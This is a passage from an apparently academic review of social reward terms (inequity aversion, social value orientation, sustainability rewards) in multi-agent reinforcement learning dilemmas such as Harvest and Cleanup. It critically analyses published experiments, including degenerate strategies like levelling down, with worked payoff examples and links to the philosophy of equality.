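A simple model in the paper's supplement helps explain why guilt needs many agents. Suppose that, in the short run, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and that a fraction q of a large group cooperates. A defector is ahead of the average by q(d − c). With a guilt weight of β, it loses βq(d − c), which exceeds its gain from defecting, d − c, only if βq is above 1. With a weight of 2, more than half of the group has to cooperate already. An agent surrounded by defectors is not ahead of anyone, so it incurs no guilt penalty when it defects. (The thresholds for the Prisoner's Dilemma were lower because a defector there gained only 2 points but finished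 5 ahead.)

The supplement's case for envy is weaker because it assumes that envious agents will fine defectors more than cooperators. It then shows that such fines can sustain some cooperation. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons for the assumption: agents may learn to cooperate to avoid fines, and agents that issue fines may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. Neither follows from the envy penalty itself, which depends only on who has more.

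Three smaller games in the supplement have no common resource to protect. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents often pressed a button that gave the other agent apples, even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples, although this earned them no task reward. The same penalty that protected the apples in Harvest thus led to levelling down in these games. The fines in Harvest helped the group because the agents that provoked them were also depleting the stock.

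Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, and that a designer must choose the mix of inequity-averse and selfish agents carefully, particularly where some agents are bound to earn more than others. All five agents in their two main games had the same abilities, whereas *Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues, considers dilemmas between unequal agents.

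### When the penalty arrives late

The penalties may have produced cooperation in two ways. They change the payoffs, so cooperation may have become an equilibrium. They also arrive well before the damage from overharvesting or neglecting the river, so they may have made an existing incentive to cooperate easier to learn. Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system" for the second reason.

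To test it, they delayed the penalties. Guilt then no longer raised the total return in Cleanup, and envy no longer raised the number of apples eaten in Harvest. Discounting somewhat reduces the effect of a delayed penalty on an agent's return, but it is otherwise the same penalty for the same behaviour. If changing the payoffs were enough by itself, most of the benefit should have remained after a short delay.

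The test does not show that the change in payoffs was unnecessary. Any delayed reward is harder to learn from, so a penalty that worked only by creating a new equilibrium could also fail when it came late. To separate the explanations, a study could give agents an early signal that does not change the equilibria, such as potential-based shaping, and see whether they still cooperate.

### A target ratio instead of a penalty for gaps

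Inequity aversion pushes every agent towards equality. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that differ in how much they give up for others, and borrowed social value orientation from psychology. Each agent has a target ratio between the others' reward and its own, expressed as an angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, the actual angle and the agent's training reward are

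$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\right|$$

The angle is calculated from rewards smoothed over time, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues. It is 0° when the agent has all the reward, 45° when the agent's reward equals the others' average, and 90° when the agent has none and the others have some. A target of 75° is met when the others average about 3.7 times the agent's own reward.

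The angle depends only on the ratio, so with a 45° target, agents that earn equally little again receive no penalty. The weight w was 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other. If the angle is in radians, an agent that misses its target by 90° loses about 0.3 points per step at the higher weight, or roughly 300 over an episode, which is more than twice what a selfish agent in the experiments earned from apples.

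McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. Besides Cleanup, they used HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with clearly separated patches of apples. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied between agents, with an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the average total return and equality for some of these populations.

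| Population in McKee and colleagues | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch E | Cleanup return | Cleanup E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

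The uniform 45° populations are the closest to a plain equality term. They were the most equal in HarvestPatch, but they collected little more than selfish agents there and almost nothing in Cleanup. (Their equality score in Cleanup means little, since E is unstable when the total is near zero.)

Populations in which every agent was an altruist, with a target of 90°, earned far more in total, but a few agents received most of it. An altruist avoids the penalty by having nothing while others have something, and not every agent can be in that position at once. Most agents worked for the others, and a few specialised in eating the apples. McKee and colleagues point out that the group's total return does not show this inequality.

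The mixed populations with an average target of 75° combined high returns with high equality, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. McKee and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but their results only partly support this because they trained no uniform population at 75°. A 75° target calls for an agent to collect some apples itself, whereas a 90° target calls for none, and this difference alone might explain much of the improvement. The researchers tested both kinds of population only at an average of 45°, where mixing raised the HarvestPatch return only from 666 to 764 and left the Cleanup return close to zero. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a somewhat higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but they found no such interaction in Cleanup. They also chose the weight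 w by testing uniform altruists, so another value might suit the 45° populations better.

The evidence for real coordination is stronger. McKee and colleagues observed 100 episodes of one successful mixed population in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept farther from other agents, which spread the harvest over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and more often went to the river while apples were still in view. These habits keep apples growing, which explains how the total could rise.

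*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to games with other incentive structures. Agents with different targets again developed different strategies, and learning to respond to such varied partners helped agents deal with unfamiliar ones in some situations.

### Social rewards chosen by evolution

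Hughes and colleagues took the form of their penalty from economics and searched for good weights, whereas Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to find both the form and the weights. The auxiliary term in Wang and colleagues' experiments is the output of a neural network with two hidden units that takes the traces of all five players as input. Agents learn from their task reward plus this output. Over a longer period, the networks that do well are copied with small random changes, and the copies replace the networks that do badly.

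When each agent had its own reward network and evolution selected networks by that agent's task reward, the networks became selfish. The agents did no better in Cleanup than agents with no social reward, which finished near zero, and only moderately better in Harvest. When all five players in an episode shared one reward network, selected by the group's total task reward, they matched the performance of Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents. Individual networks also worked well if cooperative agents played mainly with each other, but this requires a reliable measure of which agents are cooperative.

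Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the traces with each player's prediction of its own future reward. Agents usually did worse with these inputs and learned less steadily, probably because the social reward was of little use until the predictions became accurate. The traces don't have to be learned, since they depend only on rewards players have already received.

The evolved networks did not always resemble an equality penalty. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights shrank almost to zero, and Wang and colleagues interpret the network as simply rewarding an agent when others earn. In Harvest, both weights grew large with opposite signs, which they interpret as a more complicated rule for preventing overharvesting. Inferring a preference from a few weights is uncertain, but the equality results are consistent with these interpretations. Equality was very high in Harvest under the shared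 networks that used traces, and generally lower in Cleanup, even when returns there were high. Because the process selected networks for total task reward, a network that raised equality without helping the group had no advantage.

### More work or better-shared work

The evolved reward for Cleanup looks more like altruism than fairness, and McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists show the limits of altruism alone. A later series of experiments combined altruism and fairness in one reward, with separate settings so each could be varied independently. A selfishness weight determines how much an agent's own return counts compared with the others'. A second setting, ρ, determines how much an even split counts, with lower values favouring equality more strongly. The reward is based on the agents' future returns rather than, as in inequity aversion, on what they have already earned, so in principle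 an agent that cleans can gain from apples that nobody has eaten yet.

The experiments compared this reward with three others in a hard two-agent setting of Cleanup that limits how much work each agent can do. Each reward had ten training runs. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode on average. In the table, E is rescaled so that it is 0 when one agent has everything, and the evenness of cleaning is the same measure applied to the agents' work.

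| Training reward | Runs in which both clean | U | E | Cleaning actions per step | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Group average | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Inequity aversion raised equality from 0.34 to 0.60 but hardly changed total reward or total cleaning. In most runs one agent still did the cleaning, and the other left it more of the apples. Inequity aversion therefore mainly redistributed reward and improved coordination little.

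Agents trained on the group average cleaned almost as much as those trained on altruism and fairness, but collected far fewer apples. One of the group-average agents did all the cleaning, and each cleaning action yielded 0.64 apples, compared with 1.03 when both agents cleaned. Sharing the cleaning therefore raised both the total collected and equality. This benefit is probably larger in the hard setting, because one agent can clean only a limited amount. In the normal setting, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with altruism and fairness and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

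With ρ fixed, agents cleaned more as the selfishness weight fell from 0.9 towards 0.1, and at first they also shared the work more evenly. At the lowest weights, both work and rewards became far less equal, much as they did among McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists. With the selfishness weight fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 to give fairness more weight barely changed the total amount of cleaning but made both work and rewards more equal.

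In two-agent Harvest, agents with inequity aversion had a U of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, which had no social term, 0.58 for agents trained on the group average, and 0.72 for altruism and fairness. Equality was also lower with inequity aversion than with selfish agents, at 0.93 compared with 0.99. The selfish agents were already depleting the apples at almost the same rate, so an equality penalty had very little to correct. In a five-agent test of the combined reward, moving ρ from 1 to −1 also made no significant difference. Only an extreme value of −10 helped, and returns still fell from their peak later in training.

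These Harvest scores come from a single random seed, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.49 could be chance. The comparison may also favour the combined reward, because the experimenters tuned its two settings for each game but describe no similar tuning of the inequity-aversion weights. With two players, an envious agent can fine only one other player, whereas in Hughes and colleagues' experiment a single envious agent restrained four others. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against inequity aversion in larger groups, but it does show that agents can be almost perfectly equal and still strip the orchard.

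## Equality penalties that produced degenerate strategies

A gap in reward is a rough sign of selfish behaviour when agents have the same abilities, as in Hughes and colleagues' main experiments, because an agent that earns much more than the others has often picked too much or left the cleaning to them. It is a poor sign when agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues built versions of Coins and Harvest with unequal agents. In Harvest, the poorer agents stopped moving under one equality penalty and appear to have attacked the richer ones under another.

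### A defector who looks like a cooperator

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two prisoners, each of whom can cooperate with the other or defect. The second has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to any sentence that prisoner receives. A reward of −3 means three years in prison.

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | First's reward | Second's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
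| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Defects | Defects | −2 | −7 | 5 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each prisoner saves a year by defecting whatever the other does, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But when the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first gets −3 and the second gets −5. Anyone who compares these raw rewards would conclude that the first prisoner had taken advantage of the second.

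An inequity penalty relies on the same mistaken comparison. The second prisoner is always behind, and defecting saves it a year and narrows the gap by 3. With a weight of α on being behind, defecting is worth 1 + 3α to it instead of 1. The first prisoner is always ahead, and defecting widens the gap by 3, so it prefers to cooperate once β, the weight on being ahead, exceeds one-third. With such weights, the only equilibrium is for the first prisoner to cooperate and the second to defect, which gives the smallest gap in the table. The two serve eight years in total, one less than if both defected but one more than if both cooperated. The first prisoner would have been better off without the penalty.

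Demir and colleagues call a dilemma asymmetric if the agents' payoffs differ for at least one of mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting a cooperator and being exploited. Every agent still has a reason to defect, but agents that behave the same way can receive different rewards.

### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

The experiments use four kinds of agent besides the standard one, which gets 1 point per coin or apple.

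| Agent | Game | Difference from a standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | Both | Gets 0.5 per item; in Coins, loses 1 when the other player takes its coin |
| High-reward | Both | Gets 1.5 per item; in Coins, loses 3 when the other player takes its coin |
| Spawn-biased | Coins | After it takes the other player's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps |
| Wide-zap | Harvest | Its beam covers a larger area |

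Low-reward agents play with high-reward agents, and the other two kinds play with standard agents. Coins has one agent of each kind and episodes of 500 steps, while Harvest has five of each and episodes of 1,000 steps. Demir and colleagues checked that the games were still dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate and confirming that defectors of both kinds earned more.

Each agent learns independently with its own deep Q-network. Demir and colleagues compared plain learners with learners that had either inequity aversion or a social value orientation of 45°, under which an agent aims to earn as much as the others do on average. They ran each experiment ten times and reported most results separately for each kind of agent. In the ordinary version of Harvest, both terms improved on plain learning with the same basic weights, so the failures below probably come from the differences between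 agents.

In Coins with unequal rewards, plain learners grabbed every coin and averaged about zero. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but less reliably for the high-reward agent. The group's total return is a poor measure of whether this agent cooperates. When it takes a low-reward player's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other player loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5, the same as if the low-reward player had taken the coin. Demir and colleagues also measured the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour, which does reveal the defection.

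### Agents that stopped moving

In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the low-reward agents trained with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty that low-reward agents incurred for falling behind.

An invented example shows how large the penalty could be. The experiments used α = 3 and β = 0.05, and the traces, or running scores, lose half their value in about six steps. Suppose all ten agents pick apples equally often, and the traces are 1.5 for high-reward agents and 0.5 for low-reward agents. Each low-reward agent is then 1 point behind five of the nine others and loses 3 × 5/9, or about 1.7 points, per step. It earns about 0.05 points per step from apples, so the penalty is about thirty times what it earns.

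The penalty gives an agent no reason to stand still. If it stopped eating while the others carried on, its trace would fall to zero and the penalty would rise to about 3.2 points per step. An extra apple would add 0.5 points of task reward and reduce penalties over the following steps by about 7 points. The α term rewards an agent that is behind for eating more or for making those ahead of it eat less, and inactivity does neither.

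More likely, the agents failed to learn what the penalty depended on. With the same numbers, every apple that a high-reward agent eats lowers each low-reward agent's reward by about 4 points over the following steps. There are five high-reward agents, often out of sight, so much of the change in an agent's reward has nothing to do with its own actions. Hughes and colleagues showed every agent all the traces, whereas Demir and colleagues describe the agent's observation only as an image of an 11 × 11 window. An agent that sees no connection between its actions and its losses may learn that walking is no better than staying put. A run with a much smaller α, or with the traces visible, would test this.

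If that explanation is right, the inactivity is not a degenerate strategy in the strict sense, because it did not raise the auxiliary score. It also did not make the agents more equal. The high-reward agents had high sustainability because they could spread their harvest over more of the episode once half the group had stopped eating. A designer who looked only at sustainability might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint. However, peace was low, and the separate results for each kind of agent showed which ones had stopped eating.

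### Attacks on the better-off

In the same game, returns and peace were higher with social value orientation than with inequity aversion. High-reward and low-reward agents fired their beams about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were deliberately firing at the high-reward ones.

The penalty rewards attacks on high-reward agents. It grows with the difference between an agent's angle and its target of 45°, and the angle rises as the others earn more relative to the agent. With traces of 1.5 for high-reward agents and 0.5 for low-reward agents, a low-reward agent has an angle of about 65°. It can bring this closer to 45° by earning more or by making the others earn less. If it keeps a high-reward agent out of play until that agent's trace has faded to zero, its own angle falls by about 4°. The same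 attack on another low-reward agent lowers it by only about 1°. Attacking a richer agent therefore improves the angle about three times as much, whether or not that agent has damaged the orchard.

This makes targeted attack a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Demir and colleagues counted how often each kind of agent fired successfully and how long each kind was out of play, but did not report who hit whom. High-reward agents might also have been hit more often because of where they stood. The equal rates of fire are harder to explain, because a high-reward agent is already below its target angle and hitting anyone moves it further away. The size of the incentive is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the angle is in radians or degrees. The weight on the difference is 0.02, so removing one high-reward agent for 25 steps reduces the penalty by only a few hundredths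 of a point if the angle is in radians. If it is in degrees, the reduction is about 2 points, or as much as four apples.

It is also unclear how far this was levelling down, which requires that nobody gains. A hit takes a competitor out of play, so the attacker can eat the apples the competitor would have taken. Agents trained without the equality term fired for this reason, and those with low rewards fired more. The term seems to have mainly changed which agents were hit.

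In Harvest with wide beams, inequity aversion raised the group's average returns, peace and sustainability compared with plain learning. But although it penalizes inequality, it also widened the gaps between wide-zap and standard agents on these measures, an effect that the group averages alone would not show.

### Scaling, weighting and local information

Demir and colleagues made three changes to both penalties. They first measure each agent's trace against the lowest and highest values that the agent itself has had so far:

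$$\text{scaled trace} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

The penalty then compares agents by where each one's reward falls within its own range. In the prison example, the first prisoner's rewards run from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. After scaling, mutual cooperation gives each 0.67, mutual defection gives each 0.33, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. The defector is now ahead, and two cooperators incur no penalty. If the prisoners train on their original rewards minus a penalty for the scaled gap, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once β is at least 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, as it was in the symmetric game.

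Scaling also removes an ambiguity in social value orientation. An agent's angle is −45° both when it has 2 points and the others average −2, and when it has −2 and the others average 2, even though it is better off than the others in the first case and worse off in the second. Scaled traces are never negative, so this ambiguity cannot arise.

The second change multiplies the weight of the social term by a number φ, which is set for each kind of agent. In Harvest with inequity aversion, φ is 4 for low-reward and standard agents and 6 for high-reward and wide-zap agents. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with an advantage or more influence over the environment should be held to a higher standard, and they compare this to progressive taxation.

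The third change removes the need to know every agent's score at every step. An agent receives the current scores of the agents it can see. For each agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view, so estimates spread from neighbour to neighbour. In Harvest, these estimates soon became fairly recent on average.

With all three changes, both players in Coins with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents became active again, and the gap in peace between the two kinds of agent disappeared under social value orientation. The differences between wide-zap and standard agents also largely disappeared.

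Demir and colleagues tested the changes only together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. In Coins, each player sees the whole board, so local information cannot explain the improvement. In Harvest with wide beams, the two kinds of agent had similar ranges, so scaling had no difference between them to correct, although it also kept the penalties from growing very large. φ is well above 1 in most cases, even for standard agents, so the repaired penalties differ from the originals in overall strength as well as in what they compare. The researchers searched for good weights for the original terms but chose φ separately for the agents in the asymmetric games, which may have favoured the repaired versions.

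Choosing φ is also difficult because advantage and influence do not always go together. A spawn-biased agent changes which coins appear, so its defections affect the game more than a standard agent's do. But these defections also hurt the spawn-biased agent, because the coins that appear are its own and the standard player takes most of them. Under inequity aversion, the spawn-biased agent has a φ of 8 and the standard player has 13.5, so the agent with the advantage has a heavier duty than the one with more influence. In a game with many kinds of agent, someone would have to decide how to weigh advantage against influence. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn these weights, but learning them still requires an objective that defines a good value.

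The ranges also depend on how the agents behave. In Coins, spawn-biased agents had a wider range than standard ones because their own defections provoked more defection in return. An agent could in principle exploit this by inflating its range. Suppose its trace is usually 3 and has never been outside the range from 0 to 4, so its scaled score is 0.75. If it strips one patch and briefly reaches 9, a trace of 3 afterwards counts as only 0.33. Other agents that dislike being ahead would then have a reason to leave it more apples. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settle quickly during training, but a range can settle at an inflated value. Conversely, if rivals always keep an agent away from the good patches, its highest trace will be low, and it will seem well off whenever it reaches that level. The formula scores an agent with little potential the same way as one that others have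 held back.

Local information depends on agents reporting their scores truthfully, which was not an issue in these experiments because the researchers programmed the exchange. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids the exchange. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies that predictor to other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It uses these estimates in an ordinary social term.

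In Harvest with unequal rewards, this method would have a low-reward agent count everyone's apples at 0.5 each and a high-reward agent count them at 1.5, so both would treat two agents that eat equally often as equal. The comparison would depend on what agents do rather than on what an apple is worth to them, and there would be no range to estimate or manipulate. However, the method requires access to all the other agents' observations and actions during training, which is much more than a view of one's neighbours.

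In their main experiments, where every agent has the same reward function, Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents in Cleanup collected more with estimates of the others' rewards than with the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In their version of Harvest, agents with access to true rewards had the highest total return, but almost all the extra reward went to one agent. The estimates were also least accurate in Harvest, partly because the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated them. Mohamed and colleagues report the lowest return in the group alongside the total because the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

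### Agents that care only about equality

An equality reward can lead to poor outcomes even when the agents have identical payoffs. The clearest case is an agent that gets no task reward at all during training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, trained such agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the two players' payoffs in a round are x and y, the equality agent's reward is

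$$1 - \frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

An equality agent gets a reward of 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, and 0 when one exploits the other. It therefore does best by matching its partner's action, and its reward is the same whether the players earn 3 points each or 1 point each. It should learn to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, and to defect against one that always defects, which leaves both equally poor. Two equality agents could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

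Tennant and colleagues placed these agents in populations of 16, where each agent chose a partner based on everyone's last move and then played one round. Among the other agents, selfish ones learned from their own payoffs, and utilitarian ones from the sum of both players' payoffs. Kind agents were rewarded for cooperating, and norm-following agents were penalized for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. There were also four antisocial counterparts, including aggressive agents, which were rewarded for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type, and trained for 30,000 episodes. Results are averages over 20 runs.

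The population with a majority of equality agents had the highest equality, though its average never exceeded 0.7. It reached this level as much through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation. Populations of mostly utilitarian or mostly kind agents cooperated considerably more, with around 70% of players cooperating by the end. Equality was also fairly high in populations with a majority of aggressive agents, because nearly everyone defected.

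Two cooperators earn 6 points in total, two defectors earn 2, and a cooperator and a defector earn 4. If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally common, the average is 4 points per pair, however many pairs match. Agents that chose at random would earn the same total, with an equality of 0.5. By this estimate, using the equality reward to raise equality from 0.5 to 0.7 added nothing to the group's reward.

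The equality reward did reduce exploitation. The lower payoff in a pair was higher in the equality population than in most others, and about as high as in the utilitarian and kind populations. The selfish agent in the equality population also learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time, while in most other populations it hardly ever cooperated. An agent that tries to match its partner's last move behaves much like a tit-for-tat player, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, and this may have given the selfish agent a reason to cooperate. However, the equality reward did not help agents find the better of the two equal outcomes.

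The norm-following agents learned to satisfy their reward by seeking out antisocial partners, since an agent that plays only with defectors can never defect against a cooperator. These partners exploited them, and they had the lowest game payoffs of any kind of agent, while their own moral reward was high in many populations. This fits the definition of a degenerate strategy better than the inactivity in Harvest does, although the added reward here enforced a norm and did not measure equality.

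### The levelling-down objection

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether equality has any value when it helps nobody. Derek Parfit, who named the levelling-down objection, argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then it would be better in one respect for sighted people to lose their sight, even if the blind gained nothing. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

Egalitarians often reply that equality is one value among several. Blinding the sighted would reduce inequality, but the harm would far outweigh that benefit, so egalitarians don't have to recommend it. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, also rejects the assumption behind the objection, that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for someone. It seems bad, for example, if wicked people live better lives than good people, even if nobody is worse off as a result. If justice can matter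 even when nobody is worse off, so can equality.

An agent trained on task reward minus an inequity penalty weighs equality against something else, as an egalitarian of the first kind does, but the only other term in its reward is its own task reward. Such an egalitarian would count a richer person's loss from an attack as a harm, whereas the same loss raises the reward of an agent that is behind. This is why a very small α was enough to make attack worthwhile in the Harvest example with fines, and why Hughes and colleagues' envious agents destroyed a richer agent's apples for no task reward. The pluralist reply can justify a concern for equality in someone who also cares about everyone's welfare, but these agents' rewards have no term for everyone's welfare.

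Prioritarians avoid the objection by not comparing people with each other. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a loss to the better-off is always bad and achieves nothing unless someone else benefits. Demir and colleagues still compare agents, but they first scale each agent to its own range. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people did not choose, such as those due to talent or circumstances, and accept those that result from responsible choices. The low-reward agents in Harvest are worse off through no choice of their own, because the designers made their apples worth a third as much. Scaling removes this inequality from the comparison and leaves mostly the differences due to behaviour, which helps to detect which agents are overharvesting, but a luck egalitarian would say that it ignores the one inequality the group ought to correct.

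## Rewards for preserving the resource

An equality penalty does not stop agents from stripping an orchard if they all harvest at the same rate. Some designers therefore add a sustainability term to reward preservation. This may be a reward for the stock that remains, a penalty for harvesting where regrowth is fragile, or a reward for S, the average time step at which agents collect. Agents can score well on any of these by harvesting too little, but how much they lose by doing so differs greatly among the three.

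### Paying for the stock

Consider a lake that holds at most 100 fish. If X is the current stock, suppose that at each step it grows by

$$g(X) = 0.4X\left(1-\frac{X}{100}\right)$$

This is logistic growth. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because few fish breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room left. A harvest is steady if it takes exactly what regrows. The largest steady harvest is 10 fish per step, at a stock of X = 50, while a stock of 20 or 80 supports 6.4.

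A planner who controls all the fishing and wants the largest long-run catch keeps the stock at 50. If the planner also receives w points per step for every fish left in the lake, the planner maximises g(X) + wX, which is highest at X = 50 + 125w. At w = 0.2, the best stock is 75 and the harvest falls to 7.5. At w = 0.4, the best stock is 100, where nothing regrows, so the planner stops fishing. This happens even though each fish caught earns 1 point, because the planner collects the 0.4 points on the whole stock at every step.

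The planner never needed the term, since a depleted lake would have hurt its own catch. With several selfish agents, the term has a problem to solve. Suppose that N agents each take a fixed fraction of the stock per step, and each chooses the fraction that gives it the most long-run reward, given what the others take. If the fractions add up to F, the stock settles at 100 − 250F. An agent that takes a fraction e and receives the full stock reward earns (e + w)X per step, and in equilibrium every agent takes

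$$e = \frac{0.4-w}{N+1}$$

The table shows what happens with ten agents.

| Stock reward | Stock | Total harvest per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 per fish, divided among the ten | 13.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 per fish, paid in full to one agent only | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 per fish, paid in full to each agent | 54.5 | 9.9 |

If the agents divide the planner's reward, they still overfish badly. An agent that takes an extra fish gains a whole point but bears only a tenth of the resulting loss in stock reward. If only one agent receives the full reward, it stops fishing, and the other nine take most of what it leaves.

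Giving all ten agents the full reward works well at the same weight that reduced the planner's harvest by a quarter. In this model, the ideal weight for N agents is 0.2(1 − 1/N), which is 0 for one agent, 0.1 for two and 0.18 for ten. A weight tuned for one group size will therefore be wrong for another.

Even at the right weight, the agents may not find this equilibrium by trial and error. When ten agents together take 36% of the stock per step, a fish that one of them spares survives only two or three steps and earns a stock reward of about 0.5, compared with 1 for catching it. The benefit of sparing it comes mainly from its offspring, which appear later and which the other agents also catch, so an independent learner may empty the lake before it learns to spare fish.

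Capping the stock reward makes its exact weight matter less. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) builds test environments for AI agents around bounded goals, so that an agent loses points for eating too much as well as too little. A designer can similarly bound a stock reward by rewarding each fish in the lake up to 50 and none beyond that. The planner then keeps the stock at 50 at any weight, and ten selfish agents can do the same at any weight of at least 0.18. But the designer has to know that 50 is the right level, which is seldom obvious outside a made-up example.

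Rewarding growth in the stock has a different effect from rewarding its level. If X′ is the next stock, a reward of w(γX′ − X) has the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues described, so it does not change the equilibria. It may help agents learn, but ten selfish agents would still have no lasting reason to keep more than 9 fish.

Another approach leaves the stock out of the reward and instead rewards each agent for a share of the others' harvest. With complete sharing, every agent in the lake has the planner's objective, and there is no stock weight to tune. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) added weighted neighbours' rewards to each controller's own in a simulated water plant. Four controllers open or close valves to supply their own sectors, the plant refills at a constant rate,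 and the episode ends if the water runs out. Most of the learning systems they compared still settled at inefficient equilibria. With neighbours' rewards included, one system, whose agents learn to send each other messages, reached an equilibrium where restraint was best for each controller and for the group.

### Charging for fragile harvests

A stock reward falls by the same amount for every fish or apple taken, although taking some does far more damage than taking others. For example, an isolated patch in Harvest might have five spots in the shape of a plus sign, all within two squares of each other. Perolat and colleagues make the probability of regrowth depend on how many apples remain nearby, which gives the following averages for this patch.

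| Apples left in the patch | Apples regrown per step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 |

Taking one or two apples from a full patch speeds up regrowth. Taking a third cuts regrowth from 0.10 to 0.03, and taking the last apple ends regrowth for the rest of the episode. A stock reward discourages taking each of these apples equally. A fragility penalty could exempt the first two apples and heavily penalize taking the last. The agent that takes the apple receives the whole penalty, so the incentive does not weaken as the group grows.

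To set such a penalty, the designer needs to know the regrowth rule and decide which agent is responsible for the depletion. If one agent reduces a patch from five apples to one and a newcomer that has not yet eaten takes the last, the newcomer receives most of the penalty. The penalty should also shrink towards the end of an episode, when an apple left on the ground has no time to produce others. Otherwise, agents would leave fruit that nobody will ever use.

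### Paying for late apples

S ignores how much agents collect. Ten apples collected evenly over 1,000 steps score about 500, the same as a thousand apples collected evenly, and a single apple taken at step 990 scores 990. A group that waits until step 900 and then strips the orchard by the end scores about 950, nearly twice as much as a group that harvests carefully throughout.

An agent trained on task reward plus w times its own average collection time therefore has a reason to wait. Collecting 100 apples evenly over a 1,000-step episode earns it 100 + 500w. If it does nothing for the first 500 steps and then collects 50 apples evenly, it earns 50 + 750w, which is more if w exceeds 0.2. Waiting halves its harvest and may not make the orchard any healthier, because a full patch does not regrow.

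S also gives every agent equal weight, regardless of how much it collects. If one agent collects a hundred apples evenly through the episode and another collects a single apple at step 900, S is about 700. An agent that never collects anything has no collection time, so the implementer must choose a value for it, and a high value would reward outcomes in which some agents collect nothing.

These faults matter less when S is not part of the training reward. If S rises together with U, the total task reward per step, that is fairly good evidence that the stock lasted longer and that the agents used it. A rise in S alone could come from agents waiting, or from agents that have stopped eating, as Demir and colleagues' low-reward agents did.

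### Profit and ecology in one reward

The 2017 experiment that comes closest to the lake example has a stock with a capacity of 1,000. von der Osten, Kirley and Miller (2017), in *Sustainability is possible despite greed*, let simulated agents choose how much effort to put into harvesting in each round. Effort costs 0.5 per unit in the basic version, and each agent receives a share of the total harvest in proportion to its effort. The agents learn by Q-learning from the reward

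$$R = w\xi + (1-w)\lambda$$

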